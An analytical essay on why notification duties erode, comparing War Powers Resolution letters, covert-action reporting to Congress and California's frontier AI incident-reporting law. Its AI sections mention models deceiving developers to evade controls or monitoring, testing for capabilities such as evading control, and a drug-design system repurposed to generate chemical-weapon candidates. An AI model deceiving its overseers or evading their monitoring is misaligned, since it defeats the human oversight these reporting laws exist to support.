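# Why mandatory notification duties erode, and what that predicts for frontier AI reporting

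## What is a notification duty, and how can one fail?

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a named overseer about a defined kind of event or fact within a set time. Presidents and agencies owe such duties to legislatures, and companies owe them to regulators. Notification duties are one kind of reporting requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) cites a count of 3,359 reporting requirements that Congress enacted in one two-year term. Many reporting requirements call for plans, studies or yearly statistics, while a notification duty applies when a particular event occurs, often one the overseer would have trouble learning about otherwise.

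The War Powers Resolution of 1973, for example, requires a US president who sends troops into fighting without a declaration of war to report it to Congress within 48 hours. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires companies that train the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to.

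### The parts of a notification duty

Any notification duty can be divided into seven parts. The United States Code's *Reporting requirement* (2023) sets out the president's duty, and the legal database CounselStack reproduces the text of California's.

| Part | War Powers Resolution | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The president | Any frontier developer |
| Recipient | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if life is in imminent danger |
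| Trigger | Forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent; enter a foreign country equipped for combat; or substantially enlarge a combat force already there | A critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event |
| Clock | 48 hours, then an update at least every six months | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
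| Content | The circumstances, the legal authority, the estimated scope and duration | The date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether internal use was involved |
| Confidentiality | No provision in the reporting section | Exempt from the public records law; the state compiles anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| Consequence | The president must end the operation after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves it | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for the largest developers |

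Whether notification is required depends mostly on the trigger, and in both laws the trigger is open to argument. The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that wrote it intended a broad meaning that included armed confrontations where no shots had yet been fired, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). But that explanation is in a committee report, not in the law.

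California's trigger is longer and more technical. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed four kinds of event in its analysis of the bill, SB 53, shortly before it passed. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed.

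The deadlines also start at different points. A president's 48 hours start when the troops go in, and the president knows when that happens, having ordered it. A developer's 15 days start only when it discovers the incident. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has fewer deadlines to meet than one with good monitoring, so the law rewards poor monitoring even though its purpose is safety.

The two laws differ more in their consequences than they seem to. California penalizes developers for failing to report, but a developer that reports on time has no further obligations under the reporting section, whatever the report reveals. The president's report starts a 60-day limit on the operation if it concerns actual or imminent hostilities. The limit also runs from the date such a report was due, so on paper a president gains nothing by withholding it. Reports under the other two triggers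 start no limit, so a president has a reason to care about which kind of report to send, as well as whether to send one.

### Why legislators choose reporting over permission

A legislature that worries about some activity could forbid it without prior approval. It often settles for a report instead, for several reasons.

The simplest reason to require notification is that the reporter knows more. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as Congress, hands a task to an agent, such as a government department, and cannot fully observe what the agent does with it. A principal that doesn't know enough to judge each decision in advance can at least require the agent to share what it knows. California's case for its AI law rested on this argument. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts, who concluded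 that AI companies have the most complete information about what their models can do and how they might cause harm. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required outside audits. Its successor relies on disclosure, and before passing it, legislators dropped even a plan for audits starting in 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

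Reporting requirements are also easy to agree on. When members of Congress disagree about whether to give the executive a new power, they can compromise by granting it on condition that the executive reports each use (Congressional Research Service, *Congressionally Mandated Reports*, 2020). Congress also has a constitutional reason to rely on reporting. For fifty years it wrote laws that let a committee or a single chamber block an executive action. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such vetoes were unconstitutional, because Congress can bind people outside it only by passing a measure and sending it to the president. Congress still writes these vetoes, usually into spending laws. "Report-and-wait" provisions remain clearly lawful. They require an agency to report its plan and then hold off for a set period, which gives Congress time to legislate or apply pressure.

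The best-known argument for this sort of oversight comes from McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which compares two ways of watching an agency. In a "police patrol" system, Congress looks for trouble itself by sampling what agencies do, reading documents and holding hearings. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain, and seek a remedy. Patrols take up legislators' time and mostly turn up things that no voter cares about. Alarms shift the work of watching onto other people and bring legislators the cases that matter to constituents. Legislators who want credit and wish to avoid blame will therefore prefer alarms. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was controlling the bureaucracy far better than its small number of patrols suggested.

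A notification duty differs from the fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's model of oversight, where someone other than the agency raises the alarm. In 2014, for instance, CNN and an inspector general revealed that veterans had died on waiting lists for government hospitals, and Congress then investigated. A notification duty instead relies on the body that may have caused the problem to report it. This still takes the overseer little effort, as McCubbins and Schwartz argued of fire alarms, but the overseer no longer has the same reason to trust the alarm.

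California's law also lets members of the public report incidents, and it protects certain employees who come forward. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Scholars have long disagreed about how far an overseer can rely on better-informed agents. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a power amounts to giving it up, and another that thinks oversight is enough to contain the problem. Rachel Augustine Potter, whose work Magazinnik covers in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, later argued that the relationship is less hierarchical than the 1984 article's alarm model implies. When legislators impose a procedure, agencies respond, sometimes by using it to their own advantage.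 A party with a duty to notify can be expected to study what triggers that duty just as carefully.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is open breach, in which an event plainly meets the trigger and the reporter sends the report late or not at all. Even this is often hard to spot. The Congressional Research Service notes that vague deadlines, and the lack of any complete list of the reports agencies owe and those they have sent, make it hard to tell whether a required report ever arrived.

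A reporter can also evade the trigger, most often by relabelling the event as something outside the definition. A government can say that fighting was too limited to count as hostilities, and an AI developer can say that a model's deception did not materially raise the risk. The reporter can do this without lying about any fact, as long as it reads a word narrowly and is fairly confident that nobody will test that reading in court. Legislators sometimes make this easier by writing a narrow trigger. Before SB 53 passed, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the theft alone would not oblige the developer to report it, even though it was a near miss (an event that could have done serious harm but did not).

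A report that arrives on time and under the right heading but contains almost no useful information is harder to call a violation. Both laws define the required content loosely enough to allow such reports. A president must give the "estimated scope and duration" of an operation, and an honest estimate might be that nobody knows. A developer must give "a short and plain statement" and may, but does not have to, amend its report as it learns more.

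Finally, legislators can repeal the duty. They do this openly, and sometimes for good reason, since old requirements pile up and cost money to meet. According to a U.S. Senate report, a 1995 statute removed or changed about 200 reporting requirements and ended all annual or routine reports to Congress after four years unless a law specifically exempted them. A broad repeal like this can end a duty because nobody defends it.

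Repeal is the only one of the four that appears in the statute book. An official compilation, the U.S. Congress' *War Powers Resolution* (2020), carries a note that the law "has not been amended". The note shows that the duty survived on paper until then, but not how much information it delivered. Erosion, the loss of that information, can be extensive even while the text stays the same.

### Why erosion is hard to measure

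Judging how well a duty works requires knowing both how many events the reporter reported and how many it should have reported. The recipient has the first number, but only the reporter could know the second, and it may not have counted.

In an invented example, 40 events meet the trigger as legislators meant it in year one, and the reporter reports 30 of them, or 75%. Over the next few years, its lawyers settle on a narrower reading. By year five, activity has grown, so 100 events meet the original trigger and 60 meet the narrower one. The reporter reports all 60. It has complied in full under its own reading, but it has reported only 60% of the events legislators meant to cover, and the number of unreported events has risen from 10 to 40.

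To the recipient, this looks like progress, because reports have doubled and the reporter can truthfully state that it has sent everything it believes it owes. A fall in reports would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer dangerous events or less candour about them. California's yearly totals will have the same limitation, since they will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed.

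The recipient can address this through independent detection, meaning any way of learning about events without relying on the reporter. Suppose that in year five journalists, leaks and inspections bring 20 qualifying events to light, and the reporter had already reported 12 of them, or 60%. Dividing the 60 reports by 0.6 gives an estimate of 100 events, which happens to be right. But this works only if the reporter reports the same share of the events that come to light as of those that stay hidden, and it has a strong incentive to prioritize events that a journalist is likely to find anyway. If it had reported 16 of the 20, the recipient would put the share at 80% and the total at 75, which is 25 too few. Estimates of this kind therefore probably overstate the share of events reported.

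### Incidents and capabilities

The discussion so far has been about reporting incidents that have already happened, but with AI it is also worth reporting what a model is able to do. Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, or evading the developer's control. These tests can reveal a capability months before anybody comes to harm.

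The California committee's analysis describes a 2022 case involving a specialised AI system, not a frontier model. Researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them new molecules that might be deadlier than any known agent. Nobody was hurt and nothing escaped, so a duty to report capabilities would have covered this alarming result, but a duty to report incidents would not.

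California's law mostly covers incidents. Its deception category excludes deception that a developer elicits in a test designed to do so. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments in an earlier, stronger draft that would have required developers to disclose when a model crossed a capability threshold. In the final version, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue set their own thresholds, publish how they use them, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

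That leaves internal use, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. The most serious risks may appear at this stage, because a capable model might learn to get around its controls while no outsider has access. The same large developers must therefore send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Internal use is about the worst case for the measurement problem. Other people can see troops deployed abroad, including the people they are fighting. When a test shows that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability, the only people who know are a few of the developer's staff and perhaps some outside testers working under contract. California's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors,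 but amendments removed that protection before passage.

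## What happened to the duty to report under the War Powers Resolution?

Compliance with the War Powers Resolution's notification duty is unusually easy to check because wars are hard to hide. Journalists, allies and enemies all publicise American military operations, and researchers can compare what presidents told Congress with what the armed forces did. Presidents have mostly sent the letters the law requires, but the 60-day limit that some of those letters should start has never forced a withdrawal.

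### What the 1973 law requires

Congress passed the law over President Nixon's veto in November 1973. The war in Vietnam had begun with presidents sending military "advisers", and it had included a bombing campaign in Cambodia that the government hid from Congress.

The first duty, in section 3, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities or into a situation where hostilities are imminent. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019) quotes the House committee's explanation that consulting meant more than informing. The president had to ask members for advice, and sometimes for approval, while the decision was still open. The House draft required the president to consult the leadership and the relevant committees, but House and Senate negotiators replaced this with vaguer wording to give the president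 flexibility. Presidents have often only briefed a few congressional leaders shortly before an operation.

Section 4(a) requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours when troops are sent into actual or imminent hostilities (section 4(a)(1)), arrive abroad equipped for combat (4(a)(2)) or substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there (4(a)(3)). The House committee said that President Kennedy would have had to report the naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and his increase in the number of advisers in Vietnam from 700 to 16,000. It said that sending another thousand troops to Europe, where 300,000 were already stationed, would not have required a report.

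Section 5(b) adds a 60-day limit, which applies only to hostilities. The operation is supposed to end at that point unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days only by certifying in writing that the troops' safety requires it while they withdraw. Section 8(d) states that the law gives the president no authority to use force that he would not otherwise have, which is hard to reconcile with some people's reading of section 5(b) as allowing 60 days of war for any reason.

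This design has two gaps. Section 4 does not require a president to say which trigger applies, so Congress may not be able to tell whether the 60-day clock is running. And the next letter is not due for six months, which is four months after that clock runs out.

### How presidents worded the letters

A president who reports "pursuant to section 4(a)(1)" concedes that hostilities exist and that the 60-day clock has started. It became standard for presidents to report "consistent with the War Powers Resolution" instead, which gives Congress much the same information without conceding either point.

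The most recent full count comes from a New York University database described in the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Methodology*. Presidents had sent more than 120 unclassified 48-hour reports by 24 July 2025, and more than 80 six-monthly updates by March 2025. At least five more 48-hour reports followed in 2026. The Congressional Research Service, using broader criteria, counted 168 reports up to March 2017, of which one cited section 4(a)(1).

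President Ford's letter of 15 May 1975 "took note" of section 4(a)(1), which starts the Resolution's 60-day clock for withdrawing forces. Cambodian forces had seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Ford had sent Marines to recover it. By the time he wrote, the fighting was over and American forces had left the area, so there was no operation left for the clock to end.

*War Powers Resolution Reporting*, by the former White House lawyer Bridgeman (2020), is the most detailed study of the letters. It covers all 105 of the 48-hour reports sent by the end of 2019. Using the executive branch's own narrow definitions, her team judged from the text that 38 of them reported hostilities. Presidents almost always described the circumstances and cited a legal authority. In 97 letters, the only authority cited was the president's constitutional power.

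The letters gave much less information about how long an operation would last. In 68 of them the president wrote, in effect, that the forces would leave when the mission was done. Another 29 gave a specific duration, but in 24 of those the operation had taken less than 48 hours, so only five of the 105 letters contained a specific forecast. Bridgeman accepts that nobody can estimate a war's length accurately after only two days. She also points out that the Defense Department generally calculates the likely scope and duration, so it should know more than Congress is told. Officials may also fear that a detailed letter would set a precedent for the next one.

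Presidents sent Congress no letter about some operations. President Reagan reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but not the shooting down of Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989. Presidents Obama and Trump did not treat the refuelling of Saudi aircraft bombing Yemen as reportable. The executive branch also holds that covert operations fall outside the law, and that it owes no 48-hour report for forces sent under an authorisation from Congress. On the second view, a president who reads an old authorisation more broadly owes fewer reports.

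### How "hostilities" shrank

The drafters of the House bill chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because they thought it was broader. Within weeks of the *Mayaguez* letter, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments gave Congress a narrower definition, under which hostilities meant American units actively exchanging fire with the enemy. In 1980 the Justice Department added that the term need not include sporadic attacks on American forces.

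Reagan's administration avoided the 60-day clock without relying on the definition of "hostilities". The US Navy fought Iran repeatedly in 1987 and 1988 while protecting oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and Reagan reported six incidents over about ten months. In the later letters he added that he considered the incident closed, so any further clash would start a new 60 days. In 1993 President Clinton's administration made a related argument about Somalia, that the clock applied only to "sustained" hostilities and not to intermittent fighting.

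The Obama administration made a more elaborate argument over Libya in 2011. American aircraft began striking Libyan forces on 19 March, and the sixtieth day after Obama's letter passed on 20 May while the NATO campaign was still under way. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the exposure of American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. Obama did not call the deadline unconstitutional. The New York Times reported that he had overruled senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department who thought the limit applied. In June the House refused to authorise the operation and, on the same day, refused to restrict its funding. The campaign continued until October.

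The Trump administration took this argument further in 2025. On 2 September the US military began attacking boats that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Trump reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the 60-day limit fell on 3 November. By then the strikes had killed more than 60 people. The Washington Post reported that the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes the executive branch's legal opinions, had told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. An official said this was because drones did most of the firing, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. Low exposure had been one of Koh's four considerations, but the administration relied almost entirely on it. On this reading the law covers less as weapons improve, because a military that can kill from beyond the range of return fire is never in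 hostilities, however many people it kills.

Presidents have also avoided the deadline by changing the legal basis they claim for an operation. Obama reported air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq on 8 August 2014, citing his constitutional powers, and sent several more letters in the following weeks. On 23 September, about two weeks before the 60 days ran out, he wrote that Congress had already authorised the campaign in the law it passed after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Whether that law covered the Islamic State was disputed, but the claim made the deadline largely ineffective.

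### The Iran war letters of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Nobody could plausibly deny that the two sides exchanged fire, so the dispute shifted from whether there were hostilities to when they ended. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project* publishes extracts from the letters that presidents send to Congress under the resolution.

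| Trump's letter | What he reported | 60 days after the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Air strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February | 1 May |
| 1 May | Hostilities had "terminated" | No new limit |
| 12 June | Strikes from 9 June, after Iran forced down an Army helicopter | 11 August |
| 29 June | Strikes on 26 and 28 June, after attacks on commercial ships | 28 August |
| 10 July | Strikes from 7 July, after more attacks on ships | 8 September |

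Trump sent the letter of 1 May on the last of the first 60 days. He wrote that he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April, that the two sides had not exchanged fire since, and that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated". This effectively reset the clock, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). He announced no withdrawal, and NOTUS reported that American forces stayed in the region and kept up a naval blockade. According to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push*, he promised in the letter to keep Congress informed "consistent with the War Powers Resolution", and told reporters the same day that he did not think the law's demand was constitutional.

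The administration's position has some merit, since it would be odd to make the president ask permission on the sixtieth day for a war that really ended on the thirty-ninth. But the House committee defined hostilities to include a tense standoff in which nobody is shooting, and a blockade enforced by warships fits that description well. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), senators called the 1 May notification false and asked Trump to publish the legal opinion behind it.

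Six days after the letter, American aircraft struck an Iranian port and the coastal city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said this did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). The Reiss Center lists no letters between 9 March, when Trump reported an operation in Ecuador, and 12 June, so he seems not to have sent a separate 48-hour letter about the May strikes. The next three letters were probably late too, since each is dated three days after the first strike it describes.

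On 3 June the government's own inspectors general announced a legally required review of the war, acknowledging that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days. Administration officials were still maintaining that hostilities were over, according to *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026).

In the July letter, Trump called the new strikes "defensive" and "limited" and said American forces remained ready for further action. On the day he signed it, he declared on social media that the ceasefire was "OVER". Three days later he announced that he was reimposing the blockade, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock* (Ordoñez and Martínez, 2026) reported that the administration meant the notice to start a new 60-day period. Senators of both parties questioned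 whether this circumvented the law, according to IANS's *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026).

The administration applied Reagan's method of closing one incident and opening another to a full-scale war. A single count from 2 March would have put the deadline at 1 May, or 31 May with the extension for withdrawal. The administration's method moved it to 8 September, and that date passed as well. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that the two sides exchanged fire again on 31 August, when Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz shut and the US Navy was blockading Iran.

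### Why nobody enforced the deadline

Section 5(c) was meant to let Congress stop an unauthorised war at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court undercut this in 1983 when it ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*. The Court did not rule on the War Powers Resolution, but its reasoning applies to any measure that binds the president without being sent to him to sign or veto.

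Later in 1983 Congress created a fast track for joint resolutions ordering a withdrawal. The president can veto these resolutions, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Thirty-four senators can therefore keep a war going even if the other 66 and the whole House want to stop it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American involvement in Yemen's war, and in 2020 they voted to bar unauthorised hostilities against Iran. Trump vetoed both measures, and the Senate failed to override either veto.

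On 23 June 2026 the Senate joined the House in adopting a concurrent resolution that directed Trump to end the war with Iran. It was the first time both chambers had used section 5(c) to order an end to an unauthorised war, according to *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (DeCamp, 2026). Most observers regarded the resolution as symbolic. The next day, after Trump had complained about the vote to Republican senators in person, the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been binding. Two Republicans changed sides, saying they wanted to give the administration room to negotiate. Two days after that vote, American forces struck Iran again.

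The Senate voted down another House-passed resolution by 50 to 49 on 24 September. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reported that it did so again by 51 to 48 on 19 November, two weeks after midterm elections in which Republicans lost heavily, partly because of the war. The war was then in its ninth month.

The meaning of "hostilities" also affects whether Congress gets to vote. In January 2026, after American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, some senators tried to force a vote on a resolution about further military action there. Republicans objected that no hostilities were under way, so the resolution did not qualify for a fast-tracked vote. Vice President JD Vance broke a tie in their favour.

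Courts have declined to settle these disputes. In 1982 a federal judge dismissed a suit by members of Congress over military advisers in El Salvador, ruling that a court could not determine whether the advisers were in hostilities. Representative Tom Campbell sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, and an appeals court held that he had no standing because Congress had other ways to stop the president. A suit over Libya failed for the same reason. The judge in the El Salvador case wrote that a court might have a real conflict to decide if Congress passed a resolution requiring a report or a withdrawal and the president ignored it. The June 2026 resolution comes closer to meeting those conditions than anything before it. But the suit that the advocacy group NIAC Action filed in September on behalf of Iranian Americans relies on the Constitution's Declare War Clause instead, asking a court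 in Washington to declare the war illegal.

Congress has had more success by cutting off funds. In 1993 it barred funding for combat operations in Somalia from March 1994, and the troops left. A president can veto a spending bill too, but he needs one to run the government. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, blames congressional silence as well as judicial retreat for the growth of presidential power, and concludes that the War Powers Resolution now works mainly as "a minimal reporting framework".

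### The arguments for and against the law

Presidents object first on constitutional grounds. Nixon argued in his veto message that the 60-day clock would take away, by a mere legislative act, powers that presidents had properly used for almost two hundred years. In May 2026, Trump called the deadline "totally unconstitutional" and said nobody had ever used it, according to The Tribune. The executive branch has not made this objection consistently. The Justice Department advised in 1980 that Congress could, as a general matter, impose a 60-day limit, and Koh's argument about Libya took the limit as given.

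The practical objections are stronger. Emergencies move faster than Congress does, and a fixed date for withdrawal lets an enemy know how long to hold out. The law is also poorly drafted. It doesn't define "hostilities", its most important word, and section 2(c), which lists the occasions when a president may use force, omits the rescue of Americans abroad, though many of the law's supporters thought presidents could order it. Of the 105 letters Bridgeman studied, 37 reported rescues, evacuations or the protection of Americans and their property. These are reasons to rewrite the law, but Congress has done little of that. In 1995 the House voted 217 to 201 against repealing its central features.

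Defenders of the law point out that presidents still send the letters. In an article for Just Security, an online forum on national security law, Bridgeman called the reporting rules arguably the most practically useful part of the law today, finding value in what Ruhl called a "minimal reporting framework." The letters put dates, targets and a legal claim on the record within days, which gives members of Congress something specific to dispute.

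Defenders also argue that the deadline still shapes decisions. Obama's change of legal basis in 2014 and Trump's letter on the sixtieth day in 2026 are hard to explain if the deadline did not matter to them. It forced each president to make a public legal claim he might otherwise have avoided, although it did not make either of them stop.

The best evidence that the law restrained presidents used to be Bridgeman's finding that Congress had authorised every major war since Vietnam, including those of 1991, 2001 and 2003. She warned, though, that her data could not show that the law was the reason. The Iran war broke that pattern. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, July 2026) argued that Trump's defiance of Congress called for firmer action.

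### Did the letters survive because they were cut loose from the clock?

One explanation for why presidents kept sending the letters is that they detached them from the 60-day limit by not citing section 4(a)(1). If every letter about fighting had committed the president to win a vote in Congress or withdraw, presidents would have sent far fewer. It fits this explanation that presidents since Nixon have objected to the 60-day limit but not to the reporting, and that the only letter that cited section 4(a)(1) concerned an operation that had already ended.

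The six-monthly updates start no clock, so on this account they should have been the easiest part of the law to obey. Yet the Reiss Center found none from before Clinton took office, almost twenty years after Congress first required them, so making a report easy to file is evidently not enough to get it filed.

Presidents also never fully separated their letters to Congress from the 60-day clock. By law, the clock runs from the date a hostilities report was due, whatever the president calls it, and administrations have continued to act as though that might matter. Otherwise Reagan would not have needed to declare incidents closed, nor Trump to declare a war over while continuing a blockade.

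The letters also benefit presidents, because each one sets out the president's claim to act on his own authority and becomes a precedent for the next. Telling Congress about air strikes that are already on the news reveals little. In 2026 a new letter was even more useful, because the administration could treat it as the start of another 60 days.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that presidents kept sending letters because they could decide afterwards what each one meant for the 60-day clock. This is still hard to test, because presidents have never routinely cited section 4(a)(1), the provision that starts the clock. The closest thing to a test came in 1983, when Reagan had Marines in Lebanon and would not concede that they were in hostilities. Congress started the clock itself, by passing a law declaring that section 4(a)(1) had applied since 29 August, the day two Marines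 were killed. The same law authorised the mission for 18 months. Reagan signed it but disputed that the clock could bind him.

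## What happened to the duty to tell Congress about secret intelligence work?

Members of Congress can check a president's war letters against the news, but they have much less information for checking his reports on covert action. US law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. In 1974 Congress created a duty to report covert actions, which it has since rewritten three times. The rewrites required presidents to put more in writing, but none set a limit on how long a president may wait before telling anyone in Congress.

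| Law | Whom the president had to tell | How soon | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes-Ryan Amendment, 1974 | The "appropriate committees" of Congress: six at first, later eight | "Timely" notice | A personal finding by the president; briefings were mostly oral |
| Intelligence Oversight Act, 1980 | The two intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | Beforehand; failing that, "in a timely fashion" | A statement of reasons if notice came afterwards |
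| 1991 rewrite | As in 1980 | As in 1980 | A written finding, at the latest 48 hours after the decision |
| 2010 changes | As in 1980, but after 180 days every committee member gets access or an explanation | As in 1980 | Written reasons for limiting notice; written notice of significant changes |

### Eight committees, then eight people

Before 1974 the CIA told a few senior members of Congress about some operations and nobody about others. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history published by the CIA, cites a Senate investigation's estimate that the agency ran more than 900 major covert projects and several thousand smaller ones between 1961 and 1975. Nobody outside the agency had reviewed three-quarters of them.

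The CIA's work in Chile brought this to an end. In early 1973 Richard Helms, the outgoing CIA director, denied to a Senate committee that the agency had passed money to opponents of Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president. The next year a congressman read classified testimony about the agency's work against Allende and told the press, and in December 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. The law required the president to approve each covert action personally, in a decision called a "finding", and to give timely notice to the foreign affairs, armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

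The law had an effect within a year. President Ford approved aid to two factions in Angola's civil war in July 1975, and the CIA briefed the six committees. Dick Clark, one of the senators who learned of the programme from the briefings, then travelled to Africa and found out for himself that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of the same factions. He sponsored a ban on further CIA spending in Angola, which Ford signed in February 1976. Congress had never before ended a covert action by denying it money.

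Neither side liked the arrangement. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told an interviewer that the briefings were often cursory, and that the few who attended could not tell other members what they had heard. The CIA complained that eight committees were too many, and its deputy director told the House Intelligence Committee in 1978 that the law had left covert action "moribund". The two intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, agreed that one general finding could cover many low-risk operations. In 1980 Congress made them the only committees with a right to be notified.

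The 1980 law also created the Gang of Eight. President Carter had not told any committee in advance about two operations in Iran. One smuggled out six Americans whom Canadian diplomats were hiding, and the other failed to rescue the hostages in the US embassy. Most members said they understood. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in future so that somebody in Congress would know. The law therefore let a president, when "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" required it, limit advance notice to eight members, who were the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

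The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reports that the sponsors expected the eight members to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write. The committees' rules do not appear to contain any such procedures, and members said that the procedures that did exist had come at the executive branch's insistence.

### Iran-Contra

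Under President Reagan, officials hid two linked operations from Congress. The first was military aid to the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In October 1984 Congress cut off money for their war, after news that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours without adequately notifying Congress. Staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, then took over the work. They secretly raised $34 million from other countries and $2.7 million from private donors, according to the American Presidency Project's *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). Reagan signed no finding. When the House Intelligence Committee questioned Oliver North, the Marine officer running the operation, he denied raising funds or giving the contras military advice.

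The second operation was the sale of missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Israel shipped 504 anti-tank missiles in August and September 1985 with Reagan's approval, and the hostage-takers released one American. Reagan signed no finding until December, when he signed one that retroactively approved a November shipment. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed the finding because it would have embarrassed the president.

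On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a new finding that authorised direct American shipments. An early draft had included the standard instruction to report the operation to Congress, but the CIA's general counsel replaced it with an instruction not to. The Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) reproduces the final version, in which Reagan cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and directed the CIA director "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until he directed otherwise.

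While the sales went on, President Reagan did not order anyone to notify Congress. The United States sold Iran 1,000 missiles in February, sent parts for other missiles from May, and sold another 500 missiles in the autumn. North used some of the profit to support the contras. Congress learned of the sales when the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* exposed them on 3 November 1986, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). That was more than nine months after the January finding and more than a year after the first shipment.

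Reagan could have told only the Gang of Eight. Officials knew how that option worked, because his White House had insisted on using it in November 1985, when he approved non-lethal aid to one of the Angolan factions. But this time the president wanted to tell nobody in Congress, so being allowed to limit notice to eight people did not help.

The committees that investigated the affair rejected security as the reason for not telling Congress. North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about the contra operation, and Iran obviously knew who was selling it missiles. The committees concluded that the staff had feared, correctly, that disclosure would cause "a storm of outrage". They thought the intelligence committees would probably have opposed the sales, as the secretaries of state and defence had from the start. Advance notice is meant to give Congress the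 chance to raise such objections, so the White House had a strong reason to avoid giving it in the cases where it would have been most useful.

The U.S. Congress's *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) found that the failure to report the contra operation had violated the notification law, which carries no penalty. Three officials pleaded guilty to withholding information from Congress, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned all three in 1992.

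### What "timely" allows

Six weeks after the magazine's story, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended Reagan's silence in *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement* (1986). The opinion starts from the premise that the Constitution gives the president almost all power over foreign affairs that it does not expressly give to Congress, and that secret missions are at the core of that power. It concludes that any law touching the power must leave the president as much discretion as its words allow. "Timely" is vague, and the Senate committee had not explained "in a timely fashion" as meaning without delay, as it had for the law's separate requirement that agencies keep the committees "fully and currently informed".

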